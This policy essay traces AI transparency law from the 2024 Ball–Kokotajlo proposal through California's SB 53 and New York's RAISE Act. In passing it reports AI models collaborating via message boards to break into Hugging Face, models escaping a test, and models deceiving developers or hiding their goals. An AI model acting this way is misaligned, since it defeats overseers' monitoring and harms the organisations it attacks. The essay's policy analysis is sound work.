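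Kokotajlo's example on the podcast was Google's Gemini, which had hidden instructions to make its pictures of people racially diverse even when users did not want that, and as a result produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. He found this funny in a 2024 chatbot, but he was terrified by the thought of a far more capable AI that everyone used and that followed an agenda known only to a few people at one company.

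In the water utility case, the spec might require the model to refuse to attack infrastructure unless the request comes from a security firm the developer has approved. The public would learn that this exception existed and who could grant it. If the model then broke into a utility for a student, nobody could credibly claim that the behavior was intended.

However, the spec would not show how often the model followed it. A company could also write a vague spec, or train the model toward goals the spec left out. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that a company could also get around the rule by saying it had no principles to publish because it simply trained its model to earn high ratings from users.

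Ball doubted that the measure would push companies far in that direction, because a model that behaves as intended is also a better product. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the models of 2024, but he expected safety and profit to conflict later. He gave the example of a method that let developers reliably read a model's reasoning but tripled the computing power the model needed. The public would learn from the spec what the company wanted from its model, but not whether the company would use that much more computing power to get it.

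### The safety case

The third measure would require developers to publish their safety cases, including those for models they used only internally. A safety case would explain why the model would pursue its intended goals or, failing that, why it would not cause a catastrophe. Developers could redact sensitive intellectual property. No regulator would have to approve the safety cases, but scientists and the public could read them and point out flaws.

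Ball and Kokotajlo meant somewhat different things by "safety case". Ball meant an explanation of why a particular model was consistent with the company's safety plan, while Kokotajlo meant an explanation of why the disasters other people worried about would not happen. Kokotajlo's version is stricter, since a model can comply with a weak plan and still be dangerous. Both were looser than the safety cases some other industries require, which may include a numerical estimate of the risk. People on Twitter scolded both men for using the term loosely, and some accused Kokotajlo of "safety washing".

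Kokotajlo meant the standard to start low. For GPT-4, he thought it would be enough to write one paragraph saying that people fear AI will take over the world, but this model isn't smart enough to do it. He expected the public to ask harder questions as models improved. A company's press office would pass these to its researchers, who would run experiments and write longer answers. He hoped this pressure could work without a bureaucracy, which seems plausible for a company that cares about its reputation.

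At OpenAI, he had seen safety questions discussed without publication. He used to ask colleagues over lunch whether their training methods might produce a model that only pretended to share people's goals. Some took the problem seriously, some thought they could solve it when the time came, and others called it silly. He wanted academics to debate the question in public. If a model kept giving dishonest answers, for instance, a small team might train it until those answers stopped, and never find out whether it had become honest or just better at hiding its dishonesty.

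OpenAI had published something of the kind in late 2023, when one of its teams released a paper on using a weaker model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people training an AI smarter than themselves. An appendix of two or three pages sketched how the technique might make an AGI honest. Kokotajlo said this was the closest thing OpenAI had to a technical plan, and that almost everyone he had asked expected it to fail. Labenz, who had read the paper as an outsider, recalled that the best results came when the strong model was freer to override the weak one, which troubled him because people would be in the weak model's position. Kokotajlo hoped to encourage this sort of criticism, though neither man said whether it had changed anything at OpenAI.

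The water utility developer might argue that its model is safe to release because a filter blocks requests for attacks. It publishes the filter's test results and redacts the details of the break-in. An outside researcher notices that the company wrote all the test requests in English. The company can run more tests or still release the model on schedule. The proposal included no check on what companies could redact, so the company could also have redacted the test languages, and the researcher would not have noticed the problem.

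### Protection for whistleblowers

Ball considered the fourth measure essential. He did not want government audits or routine investigations, so officials would depend on employees to tell them when a company broke its own plan. In the Time article, he and Kokotajlo proposed using the whistleblower protections in the final text of SB 1047 as a starting point. These would have protected employees who reported extreme risks or violations of the law. Ball had opposed the bill but thought these protections were close to ideal.

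On the podcast, both men said employees should report privately to the government, perhaps to the AI Safety Institute or the Justice Department. Ball reasoned that an employee often cannot prove a claim without revealing trade secrets. Private reporting could let officials see the unredacted evidence, but the public might learn nothing unless the officials acted on it.

Kokotajlo wanted employees to report broken promises. He said the launch of GPT-4 in India violated the company's own safety procedure, and nobody outside heard about it at the time. The model was harmless, but he wanted outsiders to catch such lapses before a more dangerous model arrived. He also wanted employees to be able to get a second opinion. If a team found its model lying and thought it had fixed the problem, a worried engineer could call a government hotline and ask experts whether the fix was good enough.

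Ball would have let companies depart from their published plans if they updated the plans or explained why, because AI changes a lot in a year.

Kokotajlo cared most about making reporting legal. When he was leaving OpenAI, some people advised him to sign the papers and criticize the company anyway, since OpenAI would look terrible if it sued. He refused. He thought many employees felt the same way and would risk their jobs to speak to the government, but only if the law clearly allowed it.

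Suppose an engineer at the water utility developer knows that the filter failed on requests in Spanish, and that her managers left those results out of the safety case. She could take them to the Institute. The outcome would depend on the penalty for a misleading safety case, which Ball and Kokotajlo left open. Without a penalty, officials could warn the utilities but might be unable to delay the release. The law would also need to cover employees like her. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53, California's later law protecting AI whistleblowers, narrowed eligibility.

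### Two aims for the same proposal

Ball said on The Cognitive Revolution that he thought the next couple of years should be "largely self governed". He doubted that anyone could write good rules for such a confusing period, but he thought legislators could improve the information that companies, employees and officials had about one another, and that this would give all of them better incentives. A company whose customers and staff can read its safety case has a reason to be careful even if no law requires it.

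He also warned that if the government oversees OpenAI, officials and executives will go to the same parties and share the same group chats, and the company will end up following the State Department's line on China. He expected officials to concentrate on the wrong dangers, joking that they would produce an AGI that never said anything offensive, "but it might kill us all".

Kokotajlo wanted the government to take decisions about frontier AI away from the companies. He still put transparency first, because he thought an informed society could later write "more competent weighty regulations". He thought AI company staff were no worse than most people, but that anyone fighting to beat competitors will find reasons to believe that winning is good for the world, and so will underestimate the risks.

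He compared AI development to SpaceX, which can let an experimental rocket explode if nobody is near it, but presumably takes much more care when astronauts are aboard. He approved of the looser approach for current models. He thought companies would need to be more careful near AGI, because one mistake could be impossible to undo, and he did not see them preparing for that change.

Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed on an underlying technical question: whether engineers could make AI behave acceptably by fixing problems as they came up. Ball's hunch was that they could, though he admitted that Kokotajlo had given him the strongest reasons to doubt it and that AI companies had an incentive to share his hunch. He also thought only those companies could properly investigate the question. Disclosure could therefore help show whether Ball was right to favor self-governance, provided companies ran the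 right experiments and published even the results that hurt them.

In their article, Ball and Kokotajlo did not say what they would do with such results or what would trigger a binding rule. If companies disclosed everything for ten years and behaved well, Ball could call the proposal a success even if no legislature ever passed a safety rule. Kokotajlo would have the disclosure he wanted, but not the safety rules.

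### The host's doubts

Labenz favored all four measures but did not trust companies to follow them in good faith. He had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and said the company had not told him what to do if he had concerns. He wondered whether some executives were so determined to build AGI first that they would take risks the public would never accept. A whistleblower law would give such executives a reason to remove likely whistleblowers before they could speak out. Labenz thought something like this was already happening, whether people were quitting or the company was pushing them out.

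Ball agreed that this was a difficult problem, but he guessed that only about 250 people really mattered at these companies, that many of them had high integrity, and that their employers could not do without them. Kokotajlo accepted that a company might fire potential whistleblowers or keep them away from important decisions. He still thought the protections were worth having, because they might work.

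Kokotajlo's career is evidence against the bet. He was willing to give up most of his wealth to speak freely, and by the time of the podcast he no longer worked at OpenAI. Labenz also said he was hearing that companies were telling fewer and fewer of their own staff about new research. Ball had the same impression and attributed it partly to security. He hoped that public documents would partly offset the secrecy by bringing in outside ideas, but employees still cannot report the results of tests they don't know about.

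Labenz then asked why the law should not also require someone outside the company to examine models during training. Kokotajlo fully supported the idea and expected Ball to object, but Ball said he wanted outside checks too, so long as the government did not do most of the checking. Ball compared the situation to early ocean trade, when merchants who kept losing ships gradually developed insurance. He hoped private organizations for evaluating AI would develop in a similar way, and named METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, as an early example. Kokotajlo replied that he supported government testing only because he knew of nothing better, and would gladly read Ball's ideas.

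Ball and Kokotajlo agreed more on testing than on regulation generally, but Ball had not said whether a company could refuse a test. A later California law, SB 813, created a class of government-approved auditors, but no developer has to use them (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

### A second agreement, with skeptics of rapid progress

In November 2025, Kokotajlo reached another agreement with people who disagreed with him about AI, this time the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity did. Kokotajlo had led *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate their own research and AI progress then speeds up enormously. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, sets out what the two sides agreed on. The three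 men wrote it with two of Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* co-authors and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who produced the first draft.

Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do virtually everything as well as top humans was 2030, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. All of them nevertheless wanted the law to require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures. They also called for stronger whistleblower protections and detailed reports on why developers believed their systems were safe. They thought the public should quickly learn about new capabilities, the rules companies try to instill in their models, and safety incidents, because rapid progress in secret could be catastrophic.

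Much of this matches the 2024 proposal, but the group went further on testing. They wanted independent auditors to evaluate models regularly during training and again at the end, and wanted governments to build their own technical expertise. They did not specify what should happen if a model failed an audit.

Ball and Kokotajlo had disagreed mainly about who should govern AI, whereas the disagreement in 2025 was mostly about how fast it would improve. Transparency appealed to people on both sides of both disputes, which is good evidence that a disclosure law can attract a broad coalition, but weaker evidence that the same coalition would support a binding rule. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years and someone who doesn't can both want to see a company's test results, because each expects the results to support their own view.

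### Kokotajlo's plan to publish the research itself

By 2026 Kokotajlo wanted far more disclosure than he and Ball had proposed. In July he and five co-authors published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that is also a policy recommendation. It proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized their method as slowing research, forcing more transparency from AI companies and spreading power among more companies and countries.

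Kokotajlo explained the plan on a Lawfare podcast in August. The United States and China would first agree to a slowdown that each could verify. New AI chips would then go to data centers where inspectors from both countries, and perhaps from neutral ones such as Switzerland, could see what was happening. Some of these centers would only run finished models for customers, whose conversations would be as private as they are now. Limits on the connections between chips would make these centers very inefficient for training new models. Companies would do their research and training in the other centers, where almost everything would be recorded and published. The plan calls this "total research transparency". Some things would still be secret, above all the finished models' weights, the numbers that someone would need to copy a model.

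Under the 2024 proposal, the water utility developer could have kept its methods secret. Under Plan A, outsiders could watch it train the model and might spot the dangerous ability before its own staff did. They could also check whether the company had trained its model to follow a hidden agenda, which they could not learn from a published model spec. Kokotajlo gave the example of a chatbot with 100 million users that quietly helped its owner's favorite candidate win an election.

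Some of his reasons now sounded like Ball's. He worried about relying on a government regulator, which might have few staff, lack expertise, or fall under the companies' influence. If everyone could see the research, outside groups could judge it and could tell if officials were punishing one company for something they let another do. He complained that OpenAI was releasing details of the Hugging Face breach a few at a time, and said that publishing the whole record would have allowed a much better discussion.

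Ball had objected to this in 2024. He did not want companies' intellectual property to become public property, because that intellectual property mattered to national security and gave companies a reason to invest. Plan A counts the loss of that commercial advantage as a benefit, since a company has less reason to race for a discovery that its rivals will immediately get. It also acknowledges drawbacks. Its very rough estimate is that about 67 percent of advances in AI methods would leak to secret projects under total transparency, compared with about 14 percent under the strictest secrecy it considers. Companies might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them. Plan A accepts these drawbacks because it considers bad regulation a bigger concern than secret projects.

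An ordinary disclosure law plays a small part in the plan. In the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that such a law matters but "doesn't really change the situation", because the companies would still be racing. He also regretted that he and his co-authors had included almost no serious domestic regulation in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thought American rules would make a deal more likely.

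### Ball's later writing and his move to OpenAI

Ball's next major work on the subject, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argued that legislators should regulate developers that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, rather than models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Its main example was OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released around the time of the SB 1047 veto. The model was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

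This approach suits the 2024 measures well because a law that covers the whole company can reach a model before it is finished. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected dangerous properties to appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. They wrote that reducing uncertainty about the risks was arguably the chief task of regulation, "at least for now". They noted that legislators could attach strict or lenient requirements to the same spending threshold, but did not recommend any. Ball put some of his ideas into a draft federal statute later that year.

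By the time the paper appeared, Ball had joined the White House, where he was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In June 2026, after leaving government, he spoke to Labenz again for The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He welcomed the similar transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the spread of private organizations that verify companies' claims. But he was alarmed by a federal program under which companies could volunteer their models for 30 days of testing before release. Intelligence agencies would run most of it, and the details would be classified. He feared that officials would test models the public had never heard of against standards the public could not see.

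In the same conversation, Ball said that companies would increasingly make their most important decisions, such as whether to let a model help build its successor, before releasing anything. A law that applies only at release would not cover those decisions. The notice of new capabilities that he and Kokotajlo had proposed would cover at least some of them, because a company would give notice when it discovered a capability, even if it had not released the model.

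Ball had come on the podcast shortly before starting a new job. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) had reported that he would lead a team there called Strategic Futures. In his newsletter post, Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he wrote that he would start on July 6 and that the team would work on proposals for legislation and on how OpenAI governs itself. He had come to believe that AI companies would shape some of the most important decisions about governing AI, if not make them outright. He wrote that his ideas about this were "hopelessly abstract" from outside, and that he needed to go inside to develop them.

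Ball had followed the industry closely and worked in the White House, and California's disclosure law had been in force for half a year, yet he still felt that he could not learn enough about these companies without joining one. This supports his original complaint about the information gap and suggests that the disclosures so far had not closed it.

The job also gives Ball a stake in the answer, because he favors self-governance and now works for one of the companies that would be governing itself. He wrote that OpenAI would not approve or edit what he published, and that he could disagree with the company in public, though he did not expect to disagree sharply. He could not discuss confidential plans, and he might be legally barred from commenting on some lawsuits.

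*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out SB 53, was published in November 2026. It listed Ball among its advisers and said he had done that work before joining OpenAI. One of the report's writers had since moved to Anthropic, and another to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report called SB 53 "a critical first step" and said it should not be the last word on how the United States governs advanced AI. Ball's listing as an adviser does not mean he agrees, and in 2024 he had doubted that anyone could write good rules for the years ahead.

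## How disclosure duties became law

When Ball and Kokotajlo published their proposal in October 2024, frontier developers already had to report to the federal government. President Biden had imposed this requirement a year earlier in Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The reports were confidential, so outsiders could not judge whether they were useful.

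President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. He did not need a vote in Congress or evidence that the reports had been worthless. The Commerce Department never finished the regulation that would have made the reports routine. In their June report for Governor Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues described the order as "since-rescinded". The federal duty rested on an executive order and lasted less than fifteen months, while California and New York put their disclosure duties into statutes.

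### The expert report and Anthropic's proposal

Bommasani and colleagues offered principles without arguing for or against any particular bill. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify," meaning that companies would publish information about their models and other people would have ways to check it. They recommended protecting whistleblowers, having outsiders evaluate models, giving those evaluators a safe harbor (legal protection for their testing), and setting up a system for reporting harmful incidents.

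One of their principles is that policymakers' early choices can set a course that is hard to leave, and they cited the founding of the internet as an example. If they are right, a legislature that starts with a weak disclosure law cannot count on a later law to strengthen it.

Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* on July 7, 2025, three weeks after the report. The company described disclosure as an interim step while industry, governments and academics agreed on safety standards, which it thought could take months or years. Its proposed law would cover only the largest developers, with suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. These companies would have to publish a safety framework and system cards and certify that they were following the framework. Lying about their compliance would be illegal,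 partly so that existing whistleblower laws would cover employees who exposed the lie.

Anthropic wrote that the disclosures could help policymakers "determine if further regulation is warranted", but did not say what findings would justify it. It also gave a reason to want the law even without further regulation. The leading companies already published such documents voluntarily, and a legal duty would stop them from withdrawing the documents as models became more powerful. But the proposal left open a loophole that Anthropic had noticed during the fight over SB 1047, which was that a company could comply by honestly following very weak safety practices.

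That same month, Senator Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53, a bill he had introduced in January. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that New York's legislature had also just passed a stricter bill, and that Sarah Lightner, a Republican legislator in Michigan, had introduced a transparency bill.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it begins training a model that will use more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

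The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which the text reproduced by AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes, for example, a chatbot that cheats thousands of people out of a few hundred dollars each.

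A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of models its own staff use. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But the state does not set the standards. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test. A company could promise to act only if a model can design a new virus unaided, and it would comply by keeping that promise.

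A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. Smaller developers' reports cover basic facts such as a contact address, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law does not entitle state officials to see it on request.

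Other information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The statute recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
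- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If no one has been harmed, only deception counts as a reportable incident. A model's break-in to another company's servers may therefore not count if it injures no one, which helps explain KQED's finding that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach.

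Large developers must also give the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents, with the companies' names removed.

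The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update. If a fired employee shows that her report contributed to the firing, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

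SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its risks, hides an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The law also requires smaller frontier developers to publish and report, but sets no civil penalty if they don't.

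### How much of the 2024 proposal survived

SB 53 does not require public notice of a major new capability, which was Ball and Kokotajlo's first measure. In the water utility case, the Office of Emergency Services should get a confidential summary within a few months if the company assesses the risk of using the model internally. The company need not tell the public anything until release day. SB 53 expressly allows the office to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to other parts of government, but it has no similar clause for internal-use summaries. The utilities would probably not know about the capability during the five months before release.

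The law also does not require a developer to publish its model spec. The closest requirement is to state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Google could have met that requirement without revealing the hidden instructions that led its image generator to produce pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

SB 53 adopted a reduced form of the safety case. Bommasani and colleagues had praised openness about safety cases because it shows how developers justify their decisions. The law requires only a summary of the assessments and their results, so a company can report that its model helped novices with four of ten steps toward a weapon without explaining why this is acceptable. Ball and Kokotajlo had also wanted developers to publish safety cases for models used only internally, but assessments of those models are now confidential.

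Whistleblower protection was the proposal most fully enacted, though it covers fewer people than Kokotajlo had in mind. A lapse like the GPT-4 launch in India would now be illegal if a large developer's published framework ruled it out. Any employee could report it under California's general whistleblower statute, which protects people who report illegal acts. An employee outside the safety team who reports a danger that involves no illegal act would have a weaker claim to protection.

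SB 53 also specifies what happens to a company that publishes a misleading safety case, which Ball and Kokotajlo left open. If leaving out the failed Spanish tests makes the water utility developer's summary materially misleading, and its managers cannot show that they acted reasonably and in good faith, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. She cannot delay the release under the statute.

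Ball and Kokotajlo had not asked for the duty to report incidents or the duty to write a framework and follow it. But the framework duty does supply the published plans their first measure depended on.

### The September amendments

The legislature weakened SB 53 considerably in the eight days before the Senate's final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis dated September 11, describes the changes. To address opponents' concerns, the legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, the figure Anthropic had suggested, to $500 million. It also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the definition.

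Other amendments reduced what anyone would learn from the law by removing provisions of the earlier bill. That bill would have required companies to publish their risk assessments for internally used models, undergo independent audits from 2030, and report several kinds of incident even if they had not yet caused harm. It would also have protected whistleblowing contractors, including people hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses.

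These cuts are hard to reconcile with the argument for learning before imposing binding safety rules. That argument is a reason to oppose a ban on releasing models, but SB 53 never contained one. In September the legislature mostly removed sources of evidence. Near misses are especially useful to a government that wants to act before a catastrophe, but the amended definition leaves most of them out. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended outside evaluation to verify what companies say. Under the final law, a company that uses no outside evaluators only has to disclose that.

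The case for keeping the internal-use assessments confidential is stronger. A detailed account of what an unreleased model can do and which safeguards failed could help an attacker. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal even the confidential summaries held by the Office of Emergency Services. The legislature could have addressed that concern by letting companies redact the dangerous details, as they are allowed to do in their other publications.

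The trade groups still opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further. They objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. They also argued that a revenue threshold would leave out small but dangerous developers. Newsom had made a similar criticism of SB 1047's thresholds, and Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. In the statute's opening findings, the legislature concedes that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", but it does not mention further legislation for large developers.

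Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the registered supporters, who also included Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. In its support letter, Anthropic said the bill would formalize practices that it and many of its competitors already followed, and that without a law they might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete. The Senate accepted the amended bill 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

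### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to keeping a binding safety rule. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act) began in March 2025 as a bill with a section on employees' rights and references to audit reports. The legislature passed it in June without either. But the version it passed still prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human involvement.

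New York's June bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for development and testing, so a company could not have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model for itself. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to someone else. New York's bill also covered some smaller models trained on the outputs of frontier models, which SB 53 may not cover if they fall below its computing threshold. Like SB 1047, the New York bill would have required developers to put safeguards in place and keep detailed test records.

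Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after the legislature had agreed to change it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments, which repealed the original text and replaced it with a close copy of SB 53. The new text dropped the ban and the duty to install safeguards.

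Hochul had a point that the June bill wasn't specific enough, since it did not say how much risk was unreasonable. But the legislature could have defined "unreasonable risk" or let a regulator define it. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. The office can consider requiring more reports and publications, but the bill gives it no express power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

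| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Near misses that companies must report | Several kinds, including stolen weights and failed safeguards, if they demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | A model deceiving its developer | A model deceiving its developer |
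| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| State access to the unredacted safety framework | On request, except where federal law requires redaction | No express right | No express right |
| Whistleblower section | None | None | For employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million |

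Like SB 53, the amended RAISE Act omits the 2024 proposal's requirements for public notice of new capabilities and a model spec, and it replaces the safety case with the same summaries. Unlike SB 53, it has no section on whistleblower protection, which Ball had considered essential, so employees must rely on the state's general employment law.

New York goes further than California in a few places. To operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must file a statement that identifies their major owners and lists contacts for the office, and they must pay the office's costs. A company that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day. A company needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office may share those summaries with other agencies, which SB 53 does not expressly allow, so in the water utility case New York's officials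 could warn their colleagues in homeland security. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed New York's final law as one that "harmonizes directly with existing rules" instead of adding to a patchwork. Companies save money if they can write one framework for both states. But New York's legislature had passed a binding safety rule, and harmonizing with California meant removing it. California's SB 53 doesn't limit what other states may require, but in this case it had roughly that effect.

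The strictest state bills have stalled while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, though Illinois also requires audits. A law that mirrors what companies already do is easier to pass and stops them from doing less, but it also produces less new evidence. Anthropic had been publishing its framework and system cards for years, so the main new information California gets from a company like it is the incident reports and internal-use summaries, which are confidential.

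The European Union's AI Act combines disclosure with binding duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer, evaluate the model, and require the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model. If a European official asks whether a company tested its filter in Spanish, the company must answer, whereas California's SB 53 does not require a reply to the same question.

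## What companies disclose and what they have reason to withhold

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so by December California had eleven months of disclosures. Only the safety frameworks and the reports on new models were public, so a legislator drafting a bill in late 2026 could read at length about what companies promised to do but find very little about what had gone wrong.

### Frameworks and model reports

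Anthropic published its framework about two weeks before the law took effect. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, with a tiered system for judging how capable a model is in each area. Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, in use since 2023, as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or "otherwise differ" from it. OpenAI made a similar split on May 28, 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties but said its existing Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

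SB 53 penalizes a company for departing from the framework it publishes under the law. If a company puts its more ambitious promises in a separate document, it can argue that the attorney general cannot fine it for breaking them. However, companies would probably promise less if the state could enforce every promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In January, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) had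 similarly criticized SB 53 for providing only "disclosure of intent" where catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.

The model reports contain more that a legislator could use. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, "critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. The rating means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI had already announced in August that the model had reached this level and that it had paused some internal work on Astra until it could add stronger security controls. SB 53 would have let OpenAI wait until release day to tell the public. The August announcement was close to the early notice that Ball and Kokotajlo had wanted. OpenAI gave it voluntarily, but it had good reason to look candid a month after the Hugging Face attack.

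OpenAI's account of the attack itself was another important disclosure that SB 53 did not require. In August its staff added details at Black Hat, a security conference. They said the models had worked together through message boards without any human involvement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Few people outside the industry would have guessed this. But Hugging Face had already caught the intrusion, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. If the models had broken into a company that didn't notice, the public might never have heard about it.

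### Alleged violations

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against such a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

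OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also had no definitive way to measure autonomy over long periods, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. It had therefore written the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its model met the condition.

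Fortune (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly applied the same kind of safeguard to models used on a large scale inside the company.

The Midas Project's accusation in September was easier to check. In its new legal framework, OpenAI says it will assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed those models under its Preparedness Framework, which, the Midas Project pointed out, does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. A court might have to decide how much of each assessment the company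 must publish. But the public still had no loss-of-control rating for these models, which were released just after others had escaped from a test.

In a modest success for disclosure, a small nonprofit with no special access could spot the gap between a company's promise and its published reports. It could do so only because both were public. Comparing them would not reveal a failed test that the company left out of its report.

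### What the state found with subpoenas

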